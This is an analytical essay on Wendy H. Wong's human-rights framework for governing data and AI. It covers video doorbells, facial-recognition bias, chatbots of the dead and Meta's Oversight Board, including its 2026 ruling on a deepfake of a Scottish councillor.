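# Wendy H. Wong's human-rights framework for governing data and AI

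## The four values, and what a video doorbell does to them

Wendy H. Wong is a political scientist at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus who argues that human rights should govern how companies and governments collect data about people and use it to build artificial intelligence (AI). On her website, Wong says she is interested in "who has power". She pursued that interest in her first two books, which are about non-governmental organisations (NGOs), the campaigning groups that get ideas such as the ban on land mines accepted across borders. She told an interviewer in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *'We, the Data'* (2023) that she began studying data after a conversation with a former adviser about AI's effects on human life, and after a maternity leave that made her uneasy about sharing personal information online.

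Wong's *We, the Data* (2023) argues that companies have turned daily life into digital records without much thought for human rights, and that the way to catch up is to return to four values that underlie those rights: autonomy, dignity, equality and community.

### Cassin's portico

Wong takes the four values from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the United Nations General Assembly proclaimed in Paris on 10 December 1948. Its thirty articles cover rights ranging from life and freedom from slavery to education and paid holidays. The declaration is not a treaty, as Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the drafting commission, told the Assembly before the final vote. It gained legal weight later, and the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) now appears with a note crediting it with inspiring more than seventy treaties. Glendon (2004) writes in *The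 Rule of Law in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* that most countries have adopted most of its rights into their own law.

René Cassin, Charles de Gaulle's chief legal adviser, sat on the commission for France and did not want people to read the document as a list. He compared it to the portico of a temple, and Glendon goes through the parts. The seven clauses of the preamble are the steps. Dignity, liberty, equality and brotherhood, from the first two articles, are the foundation blocks. On them stand four columns of rights:

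- those of the individual as such, for instance freedom from torture and a fair trial
- those of people in relation to one another and to groups, among them privacy, family and property
- spiritual, public and political rights
- economic, social and cultural rights

The last three articles form the pediment on top, and they set the rights alongside limits, duties and a social order in which people could enjoy them. Wong prints a drawing of this portico and uses its foundation blocks in her own framework. This is close to what Cassin intended, since he meant the opening general principles to guide how people read the rest.

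All four values appear in Article 1, which says people are "born free and equal in dignity and rights" and "should act towards one another in a spirit of brotherhood". *Article by Article*, a commentary on the UDHR, quotes Cassin naming only three of them to the 1948 Assembly, when he said the document rested on liberty, equality and fraternity, as the French declaration of 1789 had.

Two of Wong's names are new, though. In a short digest of *We, the Data* for the Next Big Idea Club, she writes that the UDHR's creators identified "autonomy, dignity, equality, and community". This is true of the ideas but not the wording, since the word "autonomy" doesn't appear in the UDHR. Wong prefers autonomy to liberty because it emphasises human agency. The change matters for her subject because Article 3 puts liberty beside life and security of person, which brings arrest and prison to mind, whereas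 a porch camera may affect what people feel free to do without confining them.

Wong gives no reason in the opening chapter for replacing brotherhood with community, although the old word plainly leaves out half of humanity. Brotherhood in Article 1 is a rule about how each person should treat others, and that duty is lost when the value becomes community, which in Wong's sense is closer to the condition of belonging somewhere. The UDHR does keep the duty in Article 29, which says everyone has duties to the community, but that article is part of the pediment and Wong builds on the foundation.

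She warns that none of the four words boils down to a simple definition, and offers working descriptions.

| Value | Wording in Article 1 | Wong's working description |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "free" | Acting unencumbered in the world; making choices and acting on them freely |
| Dignity | "dignity" | The worth of a person, in both feeling and treatment |
| Equality | "equal" | Treatment without discrimination and up to a certain baseline |
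| Community | "brotherhood" | Sociality and membership |

In the Schwartz Reisman Institute interview, Wong explains why she goes back to values instead of relying on specific rights such as privacy and free expression. There are dozens of international human rights, and the effect of data on each of them may change as AI advances, so she wanted tools that would last longer than a right-by-right audit. She also thinks privacy is a weak argument to rely on, because people who believe they have done nothing wrong reply "So what?" and the discussion stops.

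The drawback of values is that they are harder to enforce in court than rights. Glendon starts from the familiar point that long lists of rights are empty words without a legal and political order to realise them, and this is even more true of Wong's four values. Wong would probably agree. She calls the book "agenda setting", and she learned in her earlier field that norms without legal force can still unite campaigners.

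### Datafication and sticky data

Wong defines datafication as the "recording, analysis, and archiving of our everyday activities as digital data". She writes that railways, electrification and the shipping container changed economies on a large scale, but none of them recorded nearly everything each person did. She calls the resulting data "sticky", like gum on a shoe, and gives four reasons in her digest.

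1. Data are about mundane things. Walking, taking a bus and looking something up are acts people cannot very well give up.
2. Data last, for practical purposes, forever. Somebody may delete a copy, but the person in the record does not know where the other copies went.
3. Data are linked. Collectors sell them, pool them and recombine them to make predictions.
4. Data are co-created. A record needs a person who acts (the data source) and a company or government that decides to record the act (the data collector), which leaves no clear owner.

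The cases of two American tenants show the harm this can do. Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two with a history of money trouble, had won a place in a housing programme, but when she went to collect her key, officials told her they had changed their minds. RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, had reported a battery conviction from when she was eighteen. The authorities were supposed to remove it from her record in return for community service and six months' probation, but the expungement had not reached the other databases. Aldaco lost the apartment. She sued RentGrow and lost, because the courts held that the company had the right to use the information.

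Samantha Johnson was looking for an apartment in Oregon in 2018 when automated background reports listed her as having committed burglary and domestic assault in Minnesota, sold methamphetamine in Kentucky, driven uninsured in Arkansas, and committed many other offenses. She had done none of these things. The software had merged her records with those of five other women, one of whom was in jail at the time. Johnson managed to convince a landlord of the mistake and got a home.

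In Wong's view, both women lost some autonomy because old records, or records about other people, limited where they could live, and Aldaco's case also concerns dignity, since a mistake from her youth still counts against her. Wong reads the different endings as a sign that stickiness affects people unequally, depending on their demographic characteristics and whether they can get someone to hear them out. She may be right, but the two cases are poor evidence for this, because only Johnson could truthfully say that the record belonged to other people. More careful name matching would have spared Johnson but not Aldaco, whose record was about the right person and persisted despite the court's promise. Aldaco's case is therefore the better example of what Wong means by sticky.

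Data-protection law calls someone in Aldaco's position a "data subject". Wong dislikes the term because political scientists use "subjects" for people who have little or no part in making the rules they live under. She considers "data citizen" but rejects it because states have let the big technology companies lead on datafication, and nobody is a citizen of a corporation. Few people can afford enough shares to influence one, either. She settles on "data stakeholder", a person entitled to a say in how others make and use data about people. People have this entitlement because they have human rights, so it doesn't depend on buying anything or on citizenship.

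Calling people stakeholders does not by itself give them a say, and Wong draws on her background in NGOs to address this. One person's data are worth almost nothing to a collector holding data on millions, so one person's refusal barely affects the collector, while giving up the device may be a serious loss for that person. Organising takes time and money that most people will not spend on a harm that is small for each of them. In earlier campaigns, such as those against torture and land mines, activists put in that time and money on everyone else's behalf and set the agenda. Wong hopes that stakeholders can do the same for data.

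### The Madeups and their doorbell

Wong's main example is the Ring video doorbell, which has a camera, a microphone and a phone app. Amazon bought Ring in 2018 for over $1 billion, and the company sold well over a million devices in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong imagines a family, the Madeups, who own one of the doorbells. They live in a big North American city, on a street with bars, shops and a lot of foot traffic. Jason works in marketing and writes a popular blog. Claire teaches high-school mathematics and used to be a software developer. Their fifteen-year-old twins, Jack and Corey, persuade Claire to buy the doorbell.

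At first everybody likes it. They greet couriers from their phones and ignore salespeople at dinner time, and Claire can see that the twins are home when she has to work late. Then neighbours complain of stolen parcels. The Madeups widen the camera's view to cover more of the street and begin sharing footage on Neighbors, Ring's app for reporting possible crime nearby.

Claire counts fifty video doorbells on the ten-minute walk to the grocery store. It occurs to her that they mostly film children, customers of the local shops, and people who have to walk or take public transport to work. She wants the family's doorbell gone. Jason is exasperated. He says they are doing nothing wrong, and surely catching thieves and keeping the twins safe matters more than whether a camera sees people going about their day. Claire replies that most of the people in the footage didn't install the cameras, and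 that some have no other way to the bus.

Wong says that devices like the video doorbell violate all four values, but she does not go through the values one by one. Applying her description of each value to the story gives a more mixed result.

The owners gain autonomy because they can decide whom to answer and from where. The twins wanted the doorbell, but their gain is less obvious, since a parent now has a log of their comings and goings. In UBC Okanagan News' *Championing human rights in a world of artificial intelligence* (2024), Wong frames autonomy as a question: "Do we have choice in how data are collected?" Commuters and other passers-by on the Madeups' street have no such choice, even if the footage turns out to be harmless. Jason could fairly say that the camera stops nobody from walking down the street, but autonomy in Wong's sense covers more than freedom of movement.

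Jason's case is stronger on dignity. Wong concedes that footage of a stranger walking by looks innocuous, perhaps even justifiable, if it is brief and helps to protect children or prevent crime. She worries about what happens to the clip afterwards. A subscriber can download it and keep it indefinitely, and some of the Madeups' neighbours post often and investigate leads, so they may end up investigating someone who was only walking home. The cameras can also threaten their owners' dignity. In one real case, a hacker took over the Ring camera in an eight-year-old girl's bedroom and shouted racial abuse at her, claiming to be Santa Claus.

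Claire's objection is strongest on equality. The owner alone chooses the camera's angle, its range and which clips to post, and on this street the person filmed is more often a child or someone without a car. Jason might answer that owners are also filmed once they leave their own porch, as Claire is fifty times on the way to the shop. That is true, but Claire has her own camera and a say in what it records, and the man waiting for the night bus may have neither. Wong's street is fictional, so how closely real streets resemble it would have to be measured.

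Husband and wife disagree most directly about community, because both appeal to it. Sharing footage makes the Madeups feel more neighbourly, and Jason admires the people who keep an eye on the local children. Claire has come to find the same street oppressive. Wong's own word, membership, fits both reactions, because the app has members and most of the people in the clips are not among them. The older term, brotherhood, would have made Claire's question sharper, because it raises the question of what the Madeups owe to a stranger on the pavement.

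Jason also has rights on his side that tend to be overlooked when the case is framed around the four values. The twins' safety comes under security of person in Article 3 of the UDHR, and the stolen parcels come under property in Article 17. Both rights belong to the columns, so anyone who argues from the foundation alone has to recast them as forms of autonomy or dignity. Wong does not do this for Jason, and she gives no figures on whether doorbells deter thieves. Her verdict that such devices, "which sometimes feel wrong, are indeed wrong" is therefore premature, even though she adds elsewhere in the chapter that society depends on knowing some things about people and that a balance has to be found. She does not say how to strike that balance when the values conflict.

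The family does not settle the matter either. Jason posts a tidied-up version of the quarrel on his blog, which gets more traffic than ever, and one commenter threatens to publish his private details. Corey backs Claire's decision to switch off the recording. Jack points out that their very expensive device is now just an ordinary doorbell and that the other fifty on the street are still running. Corey asks whether someone shouldn't start, which raises the collective-action problem again, this time among neighbors.

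### Police access and face recognition in 2026

The book's account of Ring and the police is now out of date. Wong reported that Ring had partnerships with at least 1,800 US law-enforcement agencies. Some had involved free doorbells, maps of Ring users and a portal through which officers could ask owners for footage without a warrant. In 2021 Ring made those requests public on the Neighbors app. Police could still go to Ring with a warrant if an owner refused.

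Ring has since replaced that request system with Community Requests, in which police working on an active investigation ask for footage and owners choose whether to share it. Gil (2026) reports in *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* that an outside company, Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, handles the files. A planned link with Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate readers, fell through early in 2026 after a Super Bowl advertisement for a Ring feature that finds lost dogs through neighbours' cameras. Critics feared that the same technique would one day be used to find people.

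The larger change limits who can open the recordings. In September 2026 Ring began rolling out Throw Away the Key Encryption, or TAKE, which Amazon intends to make the default for all Ring customers worldwide. Ring holds a copy of the keys to a customer's videos for 24 hours, so that features such as video search can work, and then deletes it. After that the keys stay on the customer's devices, and the app shares one with Ring temporarily only when an older clip needs processing. Ring told Gil that if it received a warrant for such an account, it would hand over subscriber details and video files that remain encrypted.

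Campaigners disagree about how much this helps. Fight for the Future calls TAKE "a big security improvement" in *Ring = ICE*, even though the page urges owners to turn their cameras off at Halloween. In *Cold TAKE*, an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) call it at best a "speed bump" on the way to the footage. In Wong's terms, TAKE makes the data less sticky for Ring and gives the owner more control. The passer-by gets no key and cannot stop an owner from sharing a clip with the police or on Neighbors. Neighbors has also reached Britain, where Sampson (2026) asks whether community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance, in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*.

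In 2023 Wong speculated about doorbells that would identify visitors, which Ring's now do. According to the complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com Inc*, the feature, Familiar Faces, launched in the United States in December 2025 and in the United Kingdom in April 2026. It is off by default. An owner who turns it on can name up to fifty people, and the phone then announces them by name. To find a match, the system has to scan everyone who comes to the door, and EFF warned before the launch that this would include postal workers, canvassers and children selling cookies. Ring deletes unnamed profiles after 30 days without a new sighting and all face data after 180. In written answers to EFF (2025), Ring denied using the data to train its models.

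The visitor has not consented to any of this, though the owner has. That is almost exactly Claire's complaint, and it is now before a federal court. In June 2026 Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia man who had visited friends and relatives with Ring cameras, sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face the feature had captured. Hagens Berman, the law firm bringing the case, lists it as active under the name *Ortega v. Amazon.com*, with an amended complaint on file. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, the original claims rest on Virginia consumer and computer-crime statutes, intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment. None is based on international human-rights law. Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of biometric privacy laws that create the kind of specific legal right Wong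 chose not to start from.

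## Facial recognition and data about the dead

The Illinois law that keeps Ring's face recognition out of the state requires a company to get a person's written permission before scanning their face. Wong doubts that rights held by individuals are enough. In *We, the Data* she argues that three familiar remedies face the same obstacle: privacy, property and the "right to be forgotten", which lets people in the European Union ask a company to erase some records about them. Two chapters, "Is your face yours?" and "Do we need human rights when we're dead?", then take up harder cases.

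### About me, but not mine

The obstacle is that a record is co-created by its source and its collector, so neither owns it outright. "It's about me, but it's not mine," Wong says of such data in UBC Magazine's *Code of ethics*.

The fact that data are co-created is an incomplete argument against owning them. A photographic portrait also takes two people, and the copyright usually belongs to the photographer. Legislators could give ownership of data to the people they describe, or make those people joint owners with the collectors. Co-creation shows only that legislators would have to choose, because data have no obvious owner before the law assigns one.

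The better argument against treating data as property is that individuals have almost nothing to bargain with, because one person's data are worth so little to a collector. Wong, Duncan and Lake make this argument in *Why data about people are so hard to govern* (2025). If everyone owned their data, most people would probably sign them away in the terms of service, and collectors would hold the same data they hold now, along with a record of the transfer.

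Wong next argues that data are about groups, which is why she avoids saying "your" data or "mine". A company learns very little from one person's habits, but with records on millions it can sort people and predict what those of a given type will do. Suppose an insurer finds that people who fill prescriptions late at night and have moved house twice in three years make more claims. A woman who fits the pattern pays more, although the pattern came from other people's records. Even if she has her own record erased, the insurer can still apply the pattern the next time she asks for a quote.

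Another problem for privacy law is deciding what counts as personal. In a passage quoted in *On data's 'practical immortality'*, Poon's review for The British Columbia Review, Wong asks about the way someone shakes a computer mouse while thinking. She calls the usual sense of personal data outdated, and notes that by 2016 researchers could identify a person from the location data of as few as two apps. European law already partly addresses this, since it counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. That definition is harder to apply to the insurer's pattern, which identifies nobody.

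Individual rights can still protect a group. The Illinois statute protects even residents who have never heard of it, because violating a right held by each of a million people is very expensive. This example doesn't refute Wong's claim that individual rights are too narrow.

### What happens to a face

Facial recognition identifies people from measurements of the face, such as the space between the eyes, as a guest explains on the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's podcast *At face value*. Current systems use a neural network, trained on many photographs, to turn each face into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. The software scores the similarity and reports a match if the score passes a chosen threshold. A phone compares its user's face with one stored face, while a police search compares a stranger's face with a whole database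 and returns the most likely candidates.

Wong wrote about facial recognition in January 2021, when investigators were using it to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol. Her article, republished as Stuff's *Facial recognition* (2021), points out that people had volunteered images of their faces in social media posts and stored photographs before anyone had settled who owns the data made from them. According to The Aquinian's *'Our lives have become Data'* (2022), she asked an audience the same question the following year and told them that anyone on a generally accessible website was probably already in a database.

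Privacy is a poor fit for facial recognition because faces are public, and Wong finds it "kind of strange" to call a face a private piece of a person. She appeals to dignity instead, arguing that faces are personal and central to how people understand one another's worth. In a warning quoted in INCLO's *Policing FRT*, the European Data Protection Board puts the objection more sharply, saying that the technology makes the face into a "human license plate" and so treats a person as an object. Passports have used faces to identify people for a century without much complaint about dignity, but a stranger can now identify everybody in the street from a distance, without asking.

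Facial recognition also threatens autonomy because people can't avoid it the way a driver can avoid number-plate cameras by leaving the car at home. Wong connects this threat with how widely companies and officials now hold the technology, and she sees a threat to community when they direct it at particular groups. A camera outside a mosque or a union meeting can keep people away even if it never misidentifies anyone.

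Banning the sale of facial data is one way to protect the face without making it property. *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (2025) argues for treating facial data as an inalienable right, which would also stop people from signing it away for nothing. This suits Wong's concern with dignity. But each person would still hold the right individually, which makes equality difficult to protect, because a person can't tell from a single wrong match that the software makes more mistakes with people like them.

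In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. They counted false negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, and false positives, where it matches pictures of two different people. False positives varied more between groups, and with many algorithms they were 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. In the application photographs, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Women had more false positives than men. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the gap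 depends partly on the faces used to train the software.

Overall accuracy has much improved since then, but the gap persists in systems that police use. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face search that officers run on the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the software still returned a candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had earlier raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained of losing leads. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says showed no significant bias in independent tests.

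False positives matter most when police act on them. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) named three Black men whom American police had wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition: Robert Williams, Nijeer Parks and Michael Oliver. In Williams's case, the software had selected an old driving-licence photograph. His case supports Wong's arguments about property and deletion more than her argument about privacy. Owning the photograph would not have helped him, because drivers have to provide one, and the state would have had good reason to refuse to delete it. But a privacy rule that barred police from searching licence photographs would have prevented his arrest.

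### Chatbots of the dead

In 2016 James Vlahos recorded 91,970 words of his dying father's memories and, with his father's agreement, built a program that could talk like him. The Dadbot, as Vlahos called it, could use his father's insults and was meant to stop joking if the user seemed sad. Poon retells the story from Wong's book, along with that of the hologram of Robert Kardashian, which in 2020 told his daughter Kim that she had married "the most, most, most, most, most genius man in the whole world".

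Vlahos went on to found HereAfter AI, which lets people record their own stories before they die. Other chatbots are made after a death from whatever data the person left behind (Peacock 2025, *When the Dead Text Back*). The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine* describes a kind of service in which a relative supplies a summary of the dead person and a history of their text messages, and a language model writes new replies in the same style.

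Ownership is even harder to apply to data about the dead than to faces. A text exchange between a father and his daughter has two authors before any company stores it. The daughter may well feel that all the messages are hers to use, but only the half she wrote is hers.

Wong objects that a program built from a dead person's records takes away their choice of what to show to whom. In The Creative Process' *Does privacy exist anymore?*, she says that people talk differently to the police than to their friends, and that making this choice is part of autonomy. The program might tell a man's grandchild, in an imitation of his voice, something he told only his brother. Wong also asks how it affects dignity if others can make a substitute for a person from the record of their life.

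In May 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI avatar of Chris Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting, forgive his killer at the sentencing hearing. Pelkey's family made the avatar, and his sister wrote its words. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI ghosts are coming* (2025) lists it among a growing number of such uses, along with start-ups that interview customers on video and create avatars to leave to their families. Pelkey's sister knew him well and may have judged correctly what he would have said, but he had no part in deciding to address the court about the sentence.

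Wong slightly overstates the problem when she writes that people currently have no way to opt out of posthumous uses of data about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover the dead but allows member states to make their own rules, and since 2016 France has let people leave instructions for storing, erasing or disclosing their data after death. These instructions are addressed to the companies that hold accounts, so they do little to stop a widower from making a chatbot out of ten years of messages on his own phone. Wong is therefore close to right about the chatbots she has in mind.

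Human rights normally belong to the living. The UDHR states that people are born free and equal, but it does not specify what they keep when they die. One answer is that the right belongs to the person while she is alive, and others must respect her decision after she dies, as with a will. This fits Wong's point about discretion and would justify an opt-out, but it does not protect people who died before anyone thought to ask them. Protecting them requires either accepting that the dead themselves are owed something, as many legal systems do when they punish the mistreatment of a corpse, or relying on the rights of the family, though in Pelkey's case the family made the avatar.

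### Al Akbar's objections

In an Indonesian response to this part of Wong's argument, *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital* ("The Colonisation of Digital Citizenship"), Al Akbar (2026) praises the book for putting people back at the centre of the debate about data and accepts its case against treating data as property. But he objects to Wong's assumption that the language of human rights is adequate, arguing that individual rights often fail to capture power that is collective and structural. He borrows Jürgen Habermas's idea that administrative and commercial logic can take over parts of life that people used to shape by talking to one another. On this view, the main danger is that citizens turn into profiles for others to manage and lose the ability to act together in public.

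Viljoen (2021) similarly argues in the Yale Law Journal for moving from the rights of individual data subjects to more democratic institutions for governing data, because any one person's claim does not capture how data affect a population.

Al Akbar acknowledges that Wong stresses community, but he gives her too little credit for how she uses the idea. In her 2023 interview, Wong describes groups that exist only because an algorithm has sorted people into them. The members did not choose the group and usually don't know they are in it, so she asks, "how can we act politically?" Tenants with a bad landlord can meet in their building, but the insurer's late-night prescription customers have no way to find each other because only the insurer has a list of their names. This is an account of structural power, and a more exact one than Al Akbar's, because it identifies what stops people from organising.

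It works less well as an argument that human rights are the remedy. Human-rights law protects groups mainly by prohibiting discrimination on named grounds. Article 2 of the UDHR lists race, colour, sex, language, religion and several others, and ends with "other status". The prescription customers would first have to discover that they were a group, and then argue that belonging to it counts as such a status. NGOs could investigate on their behalf, as Wong hopes, if the insurer gave them access to the model.

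Her later work with Duncan and Lake goes further towards Al Akbar's position. Wong and colleagues argue that data are most useful to whoever already has the most, which produces natural oligopolies, and that the same imbalance will reappear in politics, so public regulation will probably fall short as well. They conclude that some form of collective governance is necessary, and one of their cases is the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada. Unlike the members of an algorithmic group, First Nations knew who they were long before anyone collected data about them. The centre's principles also begin with ownership by the community, so a people may be able to make a property claim that would be hopeless for one person.

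Wong has answered perhaps half of the objection about collective power. She sees the problem clearly, but the remedy she has found so far suits groups that already exist.

Al Akbar also complains that stickiness describes how data cling to people without explaining why that should matter morally. The idea of algorithmic groups doesn't answer this complaint, and Wong's opening chapter seems to support him. Wong writes that if data are sticky to people, then "humans ought also be sticky to data", meaning that nobody should treat data about people as mere objects. Wong gives no argument for the "ought", and one thing can stick to another without any moral consequence.

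Al Akbar tries to supply the missing reason by drawing on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French philosopher who held that people experience the world through their bodies. On this view, a location history or a sleep record is a trace of a life somebody lived, and deserves respect as an extension of that person. The argument is persuasive for a face or a heartbeat, but it fails for Samantha Johnson, the Oregon tenant whose background report contained other women's crimes. The report was not a trace of her life, yet she nearly lost a home because of it. It was wrong because of its effect on her freedom to live where she chose, which Wong's four values explain without any theory of the body. The dead are a harder case for Wong, because a chatbot can no longer deprive Vlahos's father of a home or a choice. If it can still wrong him, the reason must be something like Al Akbar's.

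## Meta's Oversight Board and the right to data literacy

Al Akbar wanted an account of collective power, and Wong's fullest account of it is her claim that large technology companies govern. In her digest, Wong defines governing as "creating order around shared expectations", which means setting rules and finding ways to enforce them. People expect governments to do this, but she thinks companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now do it too through the platforms they control.

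Some of Wong's examples in *Big Tech* (2024) are small. Twitter limited every message to 140 characters, then 280, and later, as X, let paying users write more. The company was deciding how people could speak and sorting them into tiers. Apple took a 30 per cent commission from app developers, who had to follow its rules to reach anyone with an iPhone. Wong's main case is Meta. Between three and four billion people use its products, more than any state can claim to govern, and its "community standards" determine what they may post.

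Meta is less like a state than its number of users suggests. It can delete an account or make a post harder to find, but it cannot tax or imprison anyone, and all its users also live under a government. Still, its decisions can affect a whole country. In 2023 Canada passed a law requiring platforms to pay news outlets, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram for everyone there. Google threatened to remove news too before it reached a deal with the Canadian government. Wong recorded her digest while both threats were pending, and argued that losing access to news harms freedom of expression and conscience and, through them, rights such as education and assembly.

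A government that cut off its citizens' news in this way would have to answer for it under the human-rights treaties it had ratified, but Meta is not a party to any such treaties because only states can ratify them.

### What companies owe

The treaties affect companies indirectly. A state that joins the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on freedoms such as speech and assembly, must respect those rights and protect people from private abuse. But this helps a Facebook user only if a government is willing and able to regulate Meta. Wong said in her 2023 interview that international law applies directly to corporations "only very rarely".

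The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies directly. John Ruggie, a political scientist, drafted them as a UN special representative, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They keep the state's duty to protect human rights, add a corporate responsibility to respect them, and call for remedies when states or companies fail to do so. Companies should avoid infringing rights, deal with harms their business is involved in, check their operations for such harms in advance, and give people somewhere to complain.

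The principles say that businesses "should" respect human rights, but they create no new legal obligations and nobody can sue under them. Wong thinks we now need to heed calls to apply human rights to corporations, and she names Ruggie among the writers who made them, but she doesn't think the responsibility to respect is enough. In the digest, she writes that businesses must respect human rights and then asks, "But what if they don't?"

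### How the Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board is the most ambitious attempt by a technology company to answer that question for itself. Wong credits the idea to Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor. Lawfare reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, spoke in April 2018 of a structure "almost like a Supreme Court". The company was then facing criticism over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

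Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) set out a plan in which the company chose a few initial members, who helped pick the next ones. After that, the Board was to take the lead in choosing new members. A trust formally appoints them and pays the Board's expenses. Facebook gave the trust $130 million at the start, and Meta later promised another $150 million. When the Oversight Board announced the second sum, it explained that the company can't take back money it has paid in.

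The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to it once Meta has turned them down, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board rules on whether a post stays up, and Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta may reject these recommendations, but it must reply publicly, within 60 days according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

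The Board tests Meta's decisions against the company's own policies and against international standards on free expression, which require a restriction on speech to be clear enough for people to follow, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, describes one example. Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", near the name of anyone on its list of dangerous people and organisations. It treated the word as praise, and removed more content over it than over any other word. In 2024 the Board objected that "shaheed" has many uses, including in ordinary reporting. After Meta adopted most of the resulting recommendations, the Board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5%.

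That change came from a recommendation that Meta was free to ignore. The Board's recommendations have a wider reach than its binding rulings, which each settle what happens to one post. The Board says Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. This is impressive given that the Board can't compel Meta to adopt them, although the percentage counts a clearer notification the same as a major change to enforcement.

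### A councillor's deepfake

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a short video that seemed to show a Labour councillor in Scotland welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women", on the grounds that white people do that too. She never said this. The video was realistic, but the sound didn't quite match her face, and the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* treats it as a deepfake, a fabrication made with AI. The video was in an album with a photograph of several named women, including the councillor, at a protest against the far right. The album and video drew more than 5,000 views.

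The councillor and one other person reported the video as bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review, so it stayed up. Both appealed, and again no human looked at it. The other person then took the case to the Board. When the Board raised it with Meta, the company concluded that the video broke none of its rules and did not need a label saying AI had made it.

On 17 September 2026 the Board overruled Meta and ordered the video's removal. Meta had argued that the video accused only some refugees of rape. The majority held that it accused refugees as a group, which Meta's rule on hateful conduct forbids. A minority replied that the video targeted the politician's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserves more protection.

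If the video had not been hateful, most Board members would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some thought that label too restrictive and preferred a milder one. Others would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies few labels in practice. The harassment complaint failed because Meta's policy gives public figures less protection than private individuals.

The councillor objected that somebody had attributed words to her that she never said, but she got the result she wanted because those words also slandered refugees. Otherwise, the majority would have let Facebook keep showing them with a warning. Wong's values make the wrong to her easier to see, because a stranger used her face and decided what she would appear to believe, which affects her autonomy and dignity. But the Board had a reason for caution, since a rule against every fake politician would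 also cover satire.

The Board's procedure fits Wong's idea of a data stakeholder rather well, because a person who was not in the video could bring the case. But the ruling came ten months after the post. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that the Board made nine recommendations across this case and a similar one about a Muslim campaigner. These recommendations may matter more to the next target than the removal does.

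### Who pays the judges

In *Big Tech*, Wong judges the Board fairly favourably. She thinks it has proved wrong some of the critics who dismissed it at its founding as cover for Facebook. It upheld Donald Trump's suspension after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol but told the company to set a time limit, and the company chose two years. It also met the whistleblower Frances Haugen and demanded more openness about moderation. Wong notes that it cites rights well beyond free expression, although no treaty obliges Meta to honour any of them. She is troubled that Meta has taken on the task of guaranteeing free expression, which usually belongs to governments.

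Wong suggested that other companies might follow Meta's example, but the Board said in December 2025 that none had. She also described the Board's funding as independent and "initially supplied by Facebook", which now looks too generous. The legal scholar Douek agrees in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) that the Board achieved meaningful independence and real reforms, but points out in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* that it has power over Meta only for as long as Meta permits.

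Events of the last two years support Douek's argument. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (Rooprai, 2026) notes that the Board objected that April that Meta had acted "hastily". Meta kept working with the Board. Its own account, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), calls the Board "industry-leading" and says the company had asked it how to extend Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, beyond the United States.

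A month after that praise, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding for 2026, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Its sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases. In May, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, by the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced a "top-up" to keep the Board running through 2028. The top-up helps the Board but doesn't contradict Platformer's report that funding might end after that year.

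The Board is still willing to criticise Meta. In a statement on elections in October, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised the company for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterms, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his country's election. It also said that Meta had still not published measures of how well its election safeguards work, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 vote.

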